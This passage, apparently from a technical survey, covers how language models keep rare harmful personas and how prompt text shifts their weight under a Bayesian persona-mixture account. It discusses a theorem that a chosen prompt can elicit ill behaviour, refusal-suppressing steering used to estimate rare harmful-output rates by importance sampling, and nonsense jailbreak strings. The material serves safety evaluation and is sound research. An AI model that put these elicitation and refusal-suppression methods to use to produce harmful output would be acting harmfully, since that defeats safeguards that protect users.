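For three of the collections, Kang and colleagues also report MAUVE, a score of how similarly human and generated texts are distributed across clusters based on meaning. A score of 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the post-trained models scored much lower. On another measure, though, post-trained Qwen2.5-14B matched the overall mix of requests, statements and other conversational moves better than its base version did.

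A MAUVE score of 0.97 is good evidence about ordinary speakers, but rare ones hardly affect it. Suppose a model matched human text perfectly except that it never produced one speaker in a thousand. MAUVE combines two KL divergences, each measured against a blend of the human and generated texts. With an equal blend, both would be below 0.001, so the score would hardly change. The samples are also too small to measure rare speakers. The Reddit test used 8,192 continuations per model, so a persona with a weight of one in 10,000 would appear less than once on average.

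Kang and colleagues' results for their "tandem model" illustrate the problem. In this setup, a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model picks one. The post-trained model could reject every hostile candidate, and the researchers suggest using it to filter harmful content. Yet the tandem model's MAUVE scores were nearly identical to those of the base models alone.

### From average opinions to whole distributions

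*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of the American public. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI (2023), the team put the questions to nine models and compared each model's default distribution of answers with the public's. They also tested whether a prompt could make a model answer like a particular group. One model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Its answers reflected the majority view of certain groups but left out the disagreement within them.

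In recent work, base models kept more of the spread in answers than fine-tuned models did. Jang and colleagues told models to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and sampled 200 answers for each of five targets. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the sampled distribution match the target.

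| Model | Mean error, base | Mean error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did better, but all three still had errors above 0.20 on both of the uneven targets with five options. Every option in the targets had a probability of at least 10%, except one that was meant never to appear, so the experiment did not test rarer answers. Jang and colleagues also used 100 of the OpinionQA questions, but only with GPT-4o, which is post-trained. When they had it answer the same question 50 times as the same simulated person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

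*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes the full probability distribution for a model's choice of a whole number from 1 to 30, which avoids sampling error. The base version of OLMo-2-7B was close to uniform, giving its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if all 30 were equally likely. In another pair of models, the base version's most likely number was 17, at 17.8%, while the post-trained version gave 99.3% to 15. That leaves 0.7% for the other 29 numbers, or about one in 4,000 each on average. The example concerns numbers rather than values, but it shows how post-training can make common answers so rare that a tester would need thousands of samples to see them.

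Surveys often report only averages, from which we can learn little about the extremes. Suppose people rate how acceptable it is to hurt someone who gets in their way, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The table gives invented results for a human population and two models.

| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 13% | 10% | 0% |
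| 4 | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| 5 (always) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Both models match the human mean exactly. Model B gives no answers above 2, and its variance differs from the human variance. Model A matches the variance too, but it never gives the answer "always acceptable", which one person in a hundred gives about such violence. Its total variation distance from the human answers is only 0.04, far smaller than the errors that Jang and colleagues measured in real base models.

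Real surveys show the same pattern. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares simulated and human answers to 22 questions. A model with no training on survey data ranked the questions by mean answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but its answers varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people. Two versions fine-tuned on survey answers reached 0.09, but a statistical test comparing whole distributions still found that one version's answers differed from people's on 21 of the 22 questions, and the other's on all 22.

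### Whether models keep the tail of their training text

No one knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers can't check directly whether a model gives rare sentences the right probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as the language, so the probability the model assigned to a sentence was that sentence's true probability. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

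The new models underestimated the probabilities of the test sentences, especially the rarer ones. After about five passes through the training data, one model had learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly, but it still underestimated those of sentences it hadn't seen. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, which then levelled off.

Any imperfect model will underestimate log probabilities on average, because the mean of log p(model) − log p(true) over sentences drawn from the language equals minus the KL divergence between the two distributions. The error also grows with rarity, which is more informative, though part of this growth may come from length, since long sentences tend to be improbable and small errors add up over their tokens.

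The missing probability had gone to other improbable sentences rather than to common ones, and some of those improbable sentences were garbled. LeBrun and colleagues tested this by altering each test sentence step by step, with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions of tokens. The model gave the garbled sentences too much probability.

A model could overestimate or underestimate rare personas. The weight it gives a hostile speaker is a sum over everything that speaker might write, and some of the garbled text that the model overestimates could still read as an angry rant. But if most of the lost probability goes to nonsense, the model underestimates every rare persona. The experiment also used separate sentences, which are too short for a persona to show much consistency.

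Later work mostly supports this, but in other settings. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) studies models that generate graphs as sequences of tokens. These models missed 13% to 22% of the probability of rare patterns, compared with at most 0.8% for more common ones, and never produced some of the rare patterns. In natural language, Kang and colleagues say base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. They give no figures for this.

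Kar (2026) offers one possible cause in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. Most developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, a rule for updating the parameters. Training pushes a rare token's probability up hard when the token appears in a batch of text, and down slightly when it doesn't. Adam divides each push by a running average of the size of recent pushes. That average is largest just after the token has appeared, so it shrinks the upward push much more than the later downward ones.

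For a simplified optimizer and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio of the probability that the model settles on to the token's true frequency:

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}$$

Here κ is the number of training steps between a token's appearances, divided by the number of steps over which the running average fades. With a common setting, where the average fades over 20 steps, a token that appears every 20 steps ends up with 77% of its true frequency, one every 100 steps with 22%, and one every 200 steps with 3%. In a small language model trained on artificial data, Adam with this setting gave the rarest tokens about 7% of their true frequency (a geometric mean). Averaging over many more steps almost removed the bias.

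Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models. At this setting, with batches of four million tokens, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. A hostile speaker also uses mostly ordinary words, so a bias against rare tokens does not necessarily produce a bias against rare personas.

### How often harmful personas appear unprompted

None of these studies was designed to estimate how often a base model produces a harmful persona when the prompt doesn't call for one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* shows that descriptions, examples and steering can elicit evil characters. Lu and colleagues made helpful characters more common in base models but did not count malicious ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models can write harmful text but report no rate. The surveys and forced choices measure preferences among answers the researchers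 supplied.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* includes a control condition that comes closest to measuring how often harmful personas appear. The base version of OLMo-3 7B continued neutral sentences about someone named Alex, such as one about how he would advise someone to get ahead quickly at work, without steering or any description of his character. The standard test has 20 such prompts with ten continuations each. The average evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 1.5 from one judge model and 2.2 from another.

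The second judge's average score of 2.2 and standard deviation of 14.4 allow a rough estimate of how many of the 200 continuations expressed the trait. The scores total about 440 points, and they can vary that much only if nearly all the points come from a few continuations with scores near 100. By this report's own calculation, four or five continuations, or about 2%, scored at least 50, the study's threshold for expressing the trait. The first judge's figures are consistent with anywhere from one to six such continuations.

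Even if the continuations were independent, the 95% interval for four or five events in 200 would extend from about 0.5% to 6%. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless continuations could also account for all of these events. Nor does one ruthless remark about careers establish a lasting persona. But if the true rate is anywhere near 2%, direct sampling could measure it with little effort. Ten thousand continuations would contain about 200 events, which would give a relative error of about 7%, and people could read every one.

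## How a prompt changes the weight of a rare persona

OLMo-3 7B rarely wrote Alex as cruel after a neutral sentence, but usually did after a paragraph about how much he enjoys making people suffer. If the model's output is a mixture of personas, Bayes' rule predicts how quickly such text should shift weight from one persona to another. By that prediction, a persona far too rare to find by sampling can become the most likely one within about a page of such text.

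### Context as evidence about the speaker

Let v be a rare persona with weight w before any context, and let u stand for all the other speakers together. The probability that v is the speaker and writes the text s is w p(s | v), and the same probability for the others is (1 − w) p(s | u). Their ratio gives the odds of v after the text. If s consists of n sentences, each probability is a product over the sentences, so

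$$\frac{p(v \mid s)}{p(u \mid s)} = \frac{w}{1-w}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, v)}{p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, u)}$$

Each fraction in the product is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely v is than the others to write sentence i, given the sentences before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds start at their prior value and each sentence adds the logarithm of its ratio.

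Suppose v starts at odds of one in a million and every sentence in the prompt is twice as likely under v. The odds are about one in a thousand after ten sentences, roughly even after 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and more than a thousand to one in favour of v after 30. The change is easy to miss until late. A tester who sampled 100 replies after each sentence would probably see no sign of v in the first 11 sentences, even if every reply from v were recognisable, but after 20 sentences about half the replies would come from v.

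Each remark's likelihood ratio depends on the earlier sentences, so 20 copies of one cruel remark are much weaker evidence of a cruel persona than 20 different ones. A kind remark would have a ratio below one and lower the odds of a cruel persona.

### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. It then splits the model's distribution over whole texts into an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

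$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Each component can contain many personas.

The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the ill-behaved component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. The second condition is very strong as stated, since even an ill-behaved component may write a neutral sentence in the middle of a cake recipe. But the proof uses it only for the prompt it constructs.

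The components must also be distinguishable. After a text of any length written by the ill-behaved component, the KL divergence between the two components' distributions over the next sentence must be greater than a fixed number β, on average over such texts. This means that however long the text already is, the ill-behaved component's next sentence must still, on average, help to distinguish it from the other component.

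Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof adds up the log of the likelihood ratio over sentences. If the ill-behaved component writes n sentences, this sum averages more than nβ, so at least one text of that length must reach nβ. That text multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by at least e^(nβ). To overcome a starting weight of α, the multiplier has to be somewhat larger than 1/α, so the required n grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The other two terms are the extra length needed to bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the component's.

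With α at one in a million, ε at 0.1 and β at log 2 (a doubling per sentence), the formula gives about 25 sentences. If training made the component a thousand times rarer without changing β, the prompt would need only ten more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for some common safeguards, under further assumptions. If a developer adds a fixed instruction to behave well, the user needs a longer prompt to elicit harmful behavior, and the extra length is proportional to the length of the instruction. If the developer samples several replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies. In a conversation, the model's polite answers become part of the context and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text.

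In the first version of the paper, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) also consider a mixture of many personas. A very rare persona can be easier to bring out than a common one if its writing is distinctive. For example, a persona with a weight of one in a billion reaches even odds in five sentences if each sentence multiplies its odds by 100. A persona with a weight of one in a thousand needs ten sentences if each one only doubles its odds.

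### Why an average does not bound a chosen context

Under the mixture, if the model writes the contexts itself, the average weight of v over those contexts equals its starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million, at most two in a million of those contexts can raise it to a half or more, so a tester who samples ordinary contexts will hardly ever come across one.

People do not sample their prompts from the model's distribution. A crime novelist may supply 20 sentences of a villain's speech for good reasons, and a hostile user may do so to elicit the harmful persona. A low average probability of the persona over ordinary prompts therefore puts no useful limit on its probability after a prompt that someone has chosen. The theorem shows that there is a prompt that elicits the persona, but not how often anyone would write it.

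Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data, or training on harmless data afterwards, seemed to correct this on standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when the test prompts included cues from the original training context.

### How trait expression changes with the number of examples

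Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy on disagreeable statements, as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, and prompted the original model with text from the copy. The KL divergence between the two models fell as the prompt grew. A line fitted to the first three sentences predicted that the original would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

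The fitted parameters are harder to believe. Over the behaviours tested, log(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. β ranged from 5 to 20, and at a β of 20 a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. This ratio probably reflects style as well as disagreeableness, because the copy also learned the form of the statements it was trained on. Wolf and colleagues call the values approximate, since the copy is not a true component of the original.

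They also found that β was about five times smaller in the base model than in the chat model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so that each bad sentence has a larger effect.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how the probability of a persona's answers changes with the number of examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona would. The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, one who held that morality is baseless and one who held that life has no meaning. Each exchange asked whether the assistant would say a given statement, and the assistant answered yes or no. They then read the probability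 of the persona's answer to a new question directly from the model.

The probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts. But if every example carried equal evidence, the log odds would rise in a straight line with the number of examples N, and they rose more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues fitted

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-d} + a m$$

In this formula, b is the starting log odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence (unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ), and d controls how fast each further example loses value. The last term represents a steering vector of strength m, which shifts the log odds by a constant amount, as if it had changed the persona's prior weight. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would bring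 the persona to even odds, with a correlation of 0.97.

Each new example in a prompt can add less evidence than the last even if the model is a mixture of personas. The alternatives to a psychopathic speaker include sarcastic and merely callous speakers, who would give many of the same answers. As the examples rule out kinder speakers, the remaining alternatives are more like the psychopathic one, so each new example does less to distinguish them from it. However, Bigelow and colleagues took the power law for this decline from earlier observations of language models rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule.

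Suppose the first sentence of the prompt doubles the odds, as in the earlier example, but d is 0.5. A persona that starts at one in a million then needs about 400 sentences to reach even odds, instead of 20. If the evidence faded so fast that its total stayed below some limit, a rare enough persona would never reach even odds.

The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of tasks. Bigelow and colleagues picked datasets on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so the results provide little evidence about personas that are hard to elicit. The formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers, and it allows only two possibilities, the persona and everything else.

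### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) considers training data from a two-step process that first draws a hidden source and then generates a sequence from it. A network that predicts such data perfectly is an exact mixture of the possible sources, weighted by Bayes' rule, and a well-trained network approximates this mixture. Web text resembles such data because it has authors, but no one knows the true set of sources or how close a large model comes to perfect prediction.

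*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides some evidence from text written in character. The opening words had much higher surprisal when the model had only its default prompt than when it was also told which role to expect. The average difference shrank over several dozen tokens. The paper's speculative interpretation is that the model updates away from the Assistant and towards the role.

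If the model is a mixture of personas and one of them has weight w, the model must give any text at least w times the probability that the persona gives it. The model's total surprisal on the text can therefore exceed the persona's by at most log(1/w), or 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million, however long the text is. The average excess per token should then shrink as the text gets longer, which fits the result. But a model that only picked up the text's vocabulary and subject would produce a similar curve.

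Studies of belief updating in general give less support to a Bayesian account. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs in context. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models inferred hidden quantities better, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but their predictions of what would happen next did not reliably improve.

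These studies test how well a model reasons about a problem, while the persona mixture concerns whose voice it continues. A model could reason poorly and still continue a speaker's voice well. Still, the gap that Jiang and Efroni found is a reason for caution about the mixture formula, which assumes that the model's predictions fully reflect whatever it infers about the speaker.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that can describe one kind of departure from Bayesian updating. To get the log odds between two candidate answers, it multiplies the prior log odds by 1 + a and then adds the evidence; a is zero for a strict Bayesian. If the same formula held for personas and a were −0.2, the one-in-a-million persona would reach even odds after 16 doublings instead of 20.

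### When a model resists the evidence

How strongly a text counts as evidence for a persona can depend on how the prompt presents it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions, many of them unrelated. In one condition the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, and in the other as documents to consult. The rate of misaligned replies was 30 percentage points higher with the earlier answers than with the documents for finance, and 32 points higher for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. People who judged the replies without knowing which condition each came from found nearly the same difference.

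A mixture of personas can explain this difference. A document full of bad advice barely changes the odds of a harmful persona, because a helpful assistant may well receive one, but bad advice from the assistant itself changes them more, because a helpful assistant would seldom have given it. However, Liu and colleagues found no difference between the two conditions in several other models. This is also consistent with a mixture, since the harmful persona might start with a much lower weight in those models, or they might treat the examples as weak evidence about the next speaker.

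Longer prompts could help to tell these explanations apart. The table applies the log-odds formula to four invented cases.

| Starting odds | Evidence per sentence | Weight after 20 sentences | Weight after 40 sentences | Sentences to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Doubles the odds | 51% | Over 99.99% | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | Doubles the odds | 0.1% | 99.9% | 30 |
| 1 in a million | Multiplies the odds by 1.2 | 0.004% | 0.15% | 76 |
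| 1 in a million | Doubles at first, then fades (d = 0.5) | 0.002% | 0.008% | About 400 |

A lower starting weight delays the rise without making it less steep, while weaker evidence makes it more gradual. With only eight examples, a few hundred replies would not be enough to tell the four cases apart. If the harmful persona's share levelled off well below 100% no matter how many examples the model received, two components with steady evidence could not explain it.

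### Whether a persona is a real unit

Some critics doubt that a model contains anything as stable as a persona. *The persona selection model* lists cases that are hard to explain in terms of personas. For example, researchers have found nonsensical strings that make models comply with harmful requests, although no recognisable character would be especially likely to write such strings. Marks and colleagues suspect that the strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant instead of selecting another character. If so, we could not predict which strings are dangerous by treating the model as a mixture of personas.

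The components may not be cleanly separable either. Zhou and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened the effect of a persona's attributes in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. They also used the pattern of changes in one model to predict the changes in another, after adjusting its overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, these predictions were less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every attribute's effect equally. Persona effects estimated in one model therefore may not hold in another.

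Defenders can fairly reply that the mixture only needs to predict the probabilities of texts, so it could be accurate even if no part of the network corresponded to a persona. But any distribution over texts can be split into components in countless ways, and Bayes' rule holds automatically for each split. Researchers can therefore test the mixture only by fixing the components in advance and predicting what the model will do in contexts they have not yet tried. Bigelow and colleagues did this for new steering strengths, but not for new personas.

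The starting weight is the hardest thing to predict for rare personas, because Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the curve and did not measure it separately. Suppose a persona has odds of one in 100 after 16 examples and even odds after 64. If every example carries equal evidence, the starting odds are about one in 460. If d is 0.5, they are one in 10,000.

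## Importance sampling with a model that misbehaves more often

The accuracy of a starting weight taken from a fitted curve depends on an assumption about how quickly evidence fades. Importance sampling, long used in fields such as finance and manufacturing, can measure a small probability without that assumption. A researcher samples outputs from a proposal model in which the event is common, then reweights them to estimate the event's probability under the target model, the one being studied. For a language model, the method estimates the elicitation probability of a prompt, so it can't separate a persona's mixture weight from the persona's chance of doing harm.

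### The estimator

For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the target writes the output x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal does. The judge's verdict h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the probability of harm, Q, unchanged:

$$Q = \mathbb{E}_p[h(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[h(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

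The last expression is an average over outputs from the proposal, so a researcher can estimate it by drawing n of them:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The ratio w is the importance weight. Anyone with access to both models' token probabilities can compute it exactly, because each model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens.

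Suppose 500 of 1,000 draws from the proposal are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 0.0002 because the proposal is 5,000 times more likely than the target to produce that output. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001 for the target's rate of harmful output. At that rate, 1,000 draws from the target would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful output.

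The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated runs equals Q, as long as the proposal can produce every output the target can. Angell and colleagues state this condition for all outputs, but it only needs to hold for harmful ones, since harmless outputs add nothing to the sum. Language models usually meet the condition because they give every token some probability at a temperature of 1. However, an unbiased estimator can still be unreliable, because its estimates can average to Q even if nearly all of them are far too low and a few are enormous.

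The ideal proposal has probabilities proportional to p(x)h(x). It produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target would, and each has a weight of exactly Q, so a single draw would give the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because scaling its probabilities to sum to one requires dividing by Q, the quantity being estimated.

A real proposal can differ from the ideal in two ways, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the relative variance:

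$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q)}{Q^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, and χ² is the squared relative standard deviation of the weights among those outputs. The first term is large when harmful outputs are scarce, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. In the worked case, r is one half and χ² is zero, so the relative error is 1/√1,000, or about 3%. Direct sampling would need ten million draws for the same precision.

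### Building the proposal

Angell and colleagues use a steered version of the target model as their proposal distribution. For harmful requests, they partly suppress the activity associated with refusing, by an adjustable amount. The steered model keeps most of the target's wording habits but complies more often. Stronger steering makes harmful outputs more common, but it also makes their wording less like what the target would write, so the importance weights become more uneven.

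Mixing brings the proposal back towards the target. At each token, the program samples from a blend of the steered model and the target, with a share α for the target. No token can then multiply the weight by more than 1/α, which is 10 if α is 0.1, but over 100 tokens the limit grows to 10¹⁰⁰. An older form of mixing, which goes back to Hesterberg's work in the 1980s, chooses one of the two models before the first token and uses it for the whole text. It computes the weight from the blend of both models' probabilities for the whole text, so the weight is at most 1/α however long the text is.

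The other setting is a switch from the steered model, which writes the first few tokens, to the unmodified target, which writes the rest. After the switch, p and q are equal at every token, so the weight stops changing and longer outputs don't make the weights more uneven. This works well if the opening determines what follows, as in Andreas's account of how an early improbable token can commit a model to a rare speaker. If the target often goes back to refusing after the switch, fewer outputs are harmful and the first term of the variance grows.

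To choose the steering strength, α and the switching point together, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. It looks for the settings that minimise the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the real one, which is the same as maximising the average of log q(x) over harmful outputs from the target. Those outputs are too rare to collect, so the researchers generate outputs with randomly chosen settings and reweight the harmful ones. They can then score every candidate on the same outputs:

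$$\hat L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i)$$

Here φ is one combination of settings, k is the number of outputs, and w is an output's probability under the target divided by its probability under the random-settings sampler. A combination gets a high score if it gives a very low probability to a harmful output that the target might plausibly produce. Such an output would later have a huge weight, so minimising the score tends to reduce the variance. In tests with 500 samples per request, the chosen proposal had a smaller squared error for every model than the alternatives with other steering strengths.

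The selection can't penalise a combination for giving too little probability to harmful outputs that never appeared in the sample. Angell and colleagues also tune on a tenth of the requests and then use one proposal for all of them, so that proposal may suit some requests poorly.

### How well it worked

For each of the 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the resulting estimate with their direct count over 10,000 answers. Most estimates agreed with the counts. They conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also found a nonzero probability of harm for considerably more requests with 500 samples from the proposal than with 1,000 from the target.

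The comparison is least informative at low rates, where the method would be most useful. As Yang and colleagues point out, one in 10,000 is the lowest nonzero rate in these direct counts. A request with that true rate yields one harmful answer on average, so the count has a relative error of about 100%, and agreement with it shows little more than that an estimate has the right order of magnitude. Angell and colleagues also leave out requests with no harmful answers in the direct sample, which their earlier counts imply would be about four fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The counts for the remaining requests may be too high. If a request's true rate is one in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000, and the measured rate is then one in 10,000 or higher.

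The second set of tests used harmless prompts that might lead a model into sycophancy or hallucination, 20 for each trait. One prompt states an opinion about working hours and asks the model to agree. Another asks about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. Angell and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with trait vectors, and a larger model scored each answer for the trait and for coherence. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait. The prompts had to be leading because both traits would have been too rare on a typical prompt for direct sampling to provide a reference.

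The method was less successful in an outside rerun. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a new method. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples, the baseline's average estimates for three categories of harmful request were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The rates measured by direct counting were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that 1,024 draws from the target would probably have given better estimates.

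The proposal in this rerun was meant to give harmful answers more often than the target, but it gave them less often in two of the categories and only slightly more often in the third. This looks like a failure of tuning rather than of the estimator, and Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, other users could have the same problem, and a tester can easily detect it by checking how many of the proposal's outputs are harmful.

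### Paraphrases and unseen requests

Because each estimate takes little compute, it is practical to study many prompts. The earlier paraphrase test, with 25 rewordings per request, covered 7,725 wordings per model. Sampling each wording directly 10,000 times would have taken 77 million answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst paraphrase.

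Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, because the highest is likely to be one that came out too high by chance. Angell and colleagues checked this by drawing 200 direct answers to the worst paraphrases. After excluding cases with an estimate of zero, they found that the results roughly matched the estimates. The high end of the range is well supported, but 200 direct answers can't confirm a rate of one in a million at the low end.

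They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among prompts that a model has yet to receive. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

$$\Pr\left[\max_{i \le n} Q(c_i) > \tau\right] = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing harm, a batch of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the paraphrases and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. Their predictions were accurate at several thresholds.

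However, this tested new wordings rather than new requests. With a random split, the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request land in the larger part is about one in 7,500, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both parts. A stricter test would keep all the paraphrases of a request in the same part. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the sample. If no prompt in the 30% exceeds τ, the estimated F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance that any new prompt exceeds τ is zero, even for a billion new prompts.

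### Uneven weights

The weight of a text is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the models accumulate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many samples this costs. For a rare event, the number needed is roughly

$$n \approx e^{D}, \qquad D = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{event})\,\|\,q\big)$$

D is the KL divergence from the target's harmful outputs to the proposal, in natural-log units (nats). The result assumes that the log weights of those outputs mostly stay close to their average. With far fewer than e^D samples, the estimate will probably be too low. Naive sampling is the special case in which q equals p, so D is log(1/Q) and the formula gives 1/Q samples, enough to expect about one harmful output.

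If the divergence grows steadily along the text, the sample size grows exponentially with length. The table gives the result for two invented rates.

| Length of output | Samples needed at 0.02 nats per token | Samples needed at 0.1 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3 | 150 |
| 150 tokens | 20 | 3.3 million |
| 1,000 tokens | 490 million | 3 × 10⁴³ |

For an event with probability one in a million, the proposal with 0.1 nats per token would already be worse than naive sampling at 150 tokens, which is why switching back to the target matters so much.

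Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give a more exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the problem gets harder and n grows, the estimate converges to the right value if and only if the weight of a harmful output drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with nQ. In the worked case, the weight is 0.0002 and nQ is 0.1, so no single output has much effect on the estimate. They also prove that a growing number of harmful outputs in the sample is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, so a proposal that produces thousands of them can still give a poor estimate.

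In their rerun, for example, Liu and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, gave one story opening a toxic continuation. About 13 in a million direct samples were toxic, which puts the probability near one in 80,000. With the steered proposal, 45% of draws were toxic, but the estimates from 40 runs of 14,336 draws each had a standard deviation three times the probability itself. The binomial formula gives a slightly smaller standard deviation for direct sampling with the same number of draws per run.

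Effective sample size, the usual warning sign, did not reveal the problem. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, here over the toxic draws. It averaged 747, which would normally suggest an error of about 4%, but it is calculated only from the weights in the sample. If a few very rare draws have enormous weights, most runs contain none of them and look precise.

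Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result about the variance estimated from the samples, which can be small long before the estimate itself is accurate. They suggest sampling until the largest single weight makes up less than some threshold, such as 1%, of the total weight. This is a better check, though they admit it can also fail.

Outputs that the judge wrongly flags are weighted too. All the weights must average about one, so the 500 harmless draws in the worked case have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by about 2/1,000, which is about 20 times the correct answer. To catch these mistakes, people can read the flagged outputs in order of weight, starting with the largest, because a handful of outputs often account for most of a suspicious estimate.

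### Kinds of harm that the proposal misses

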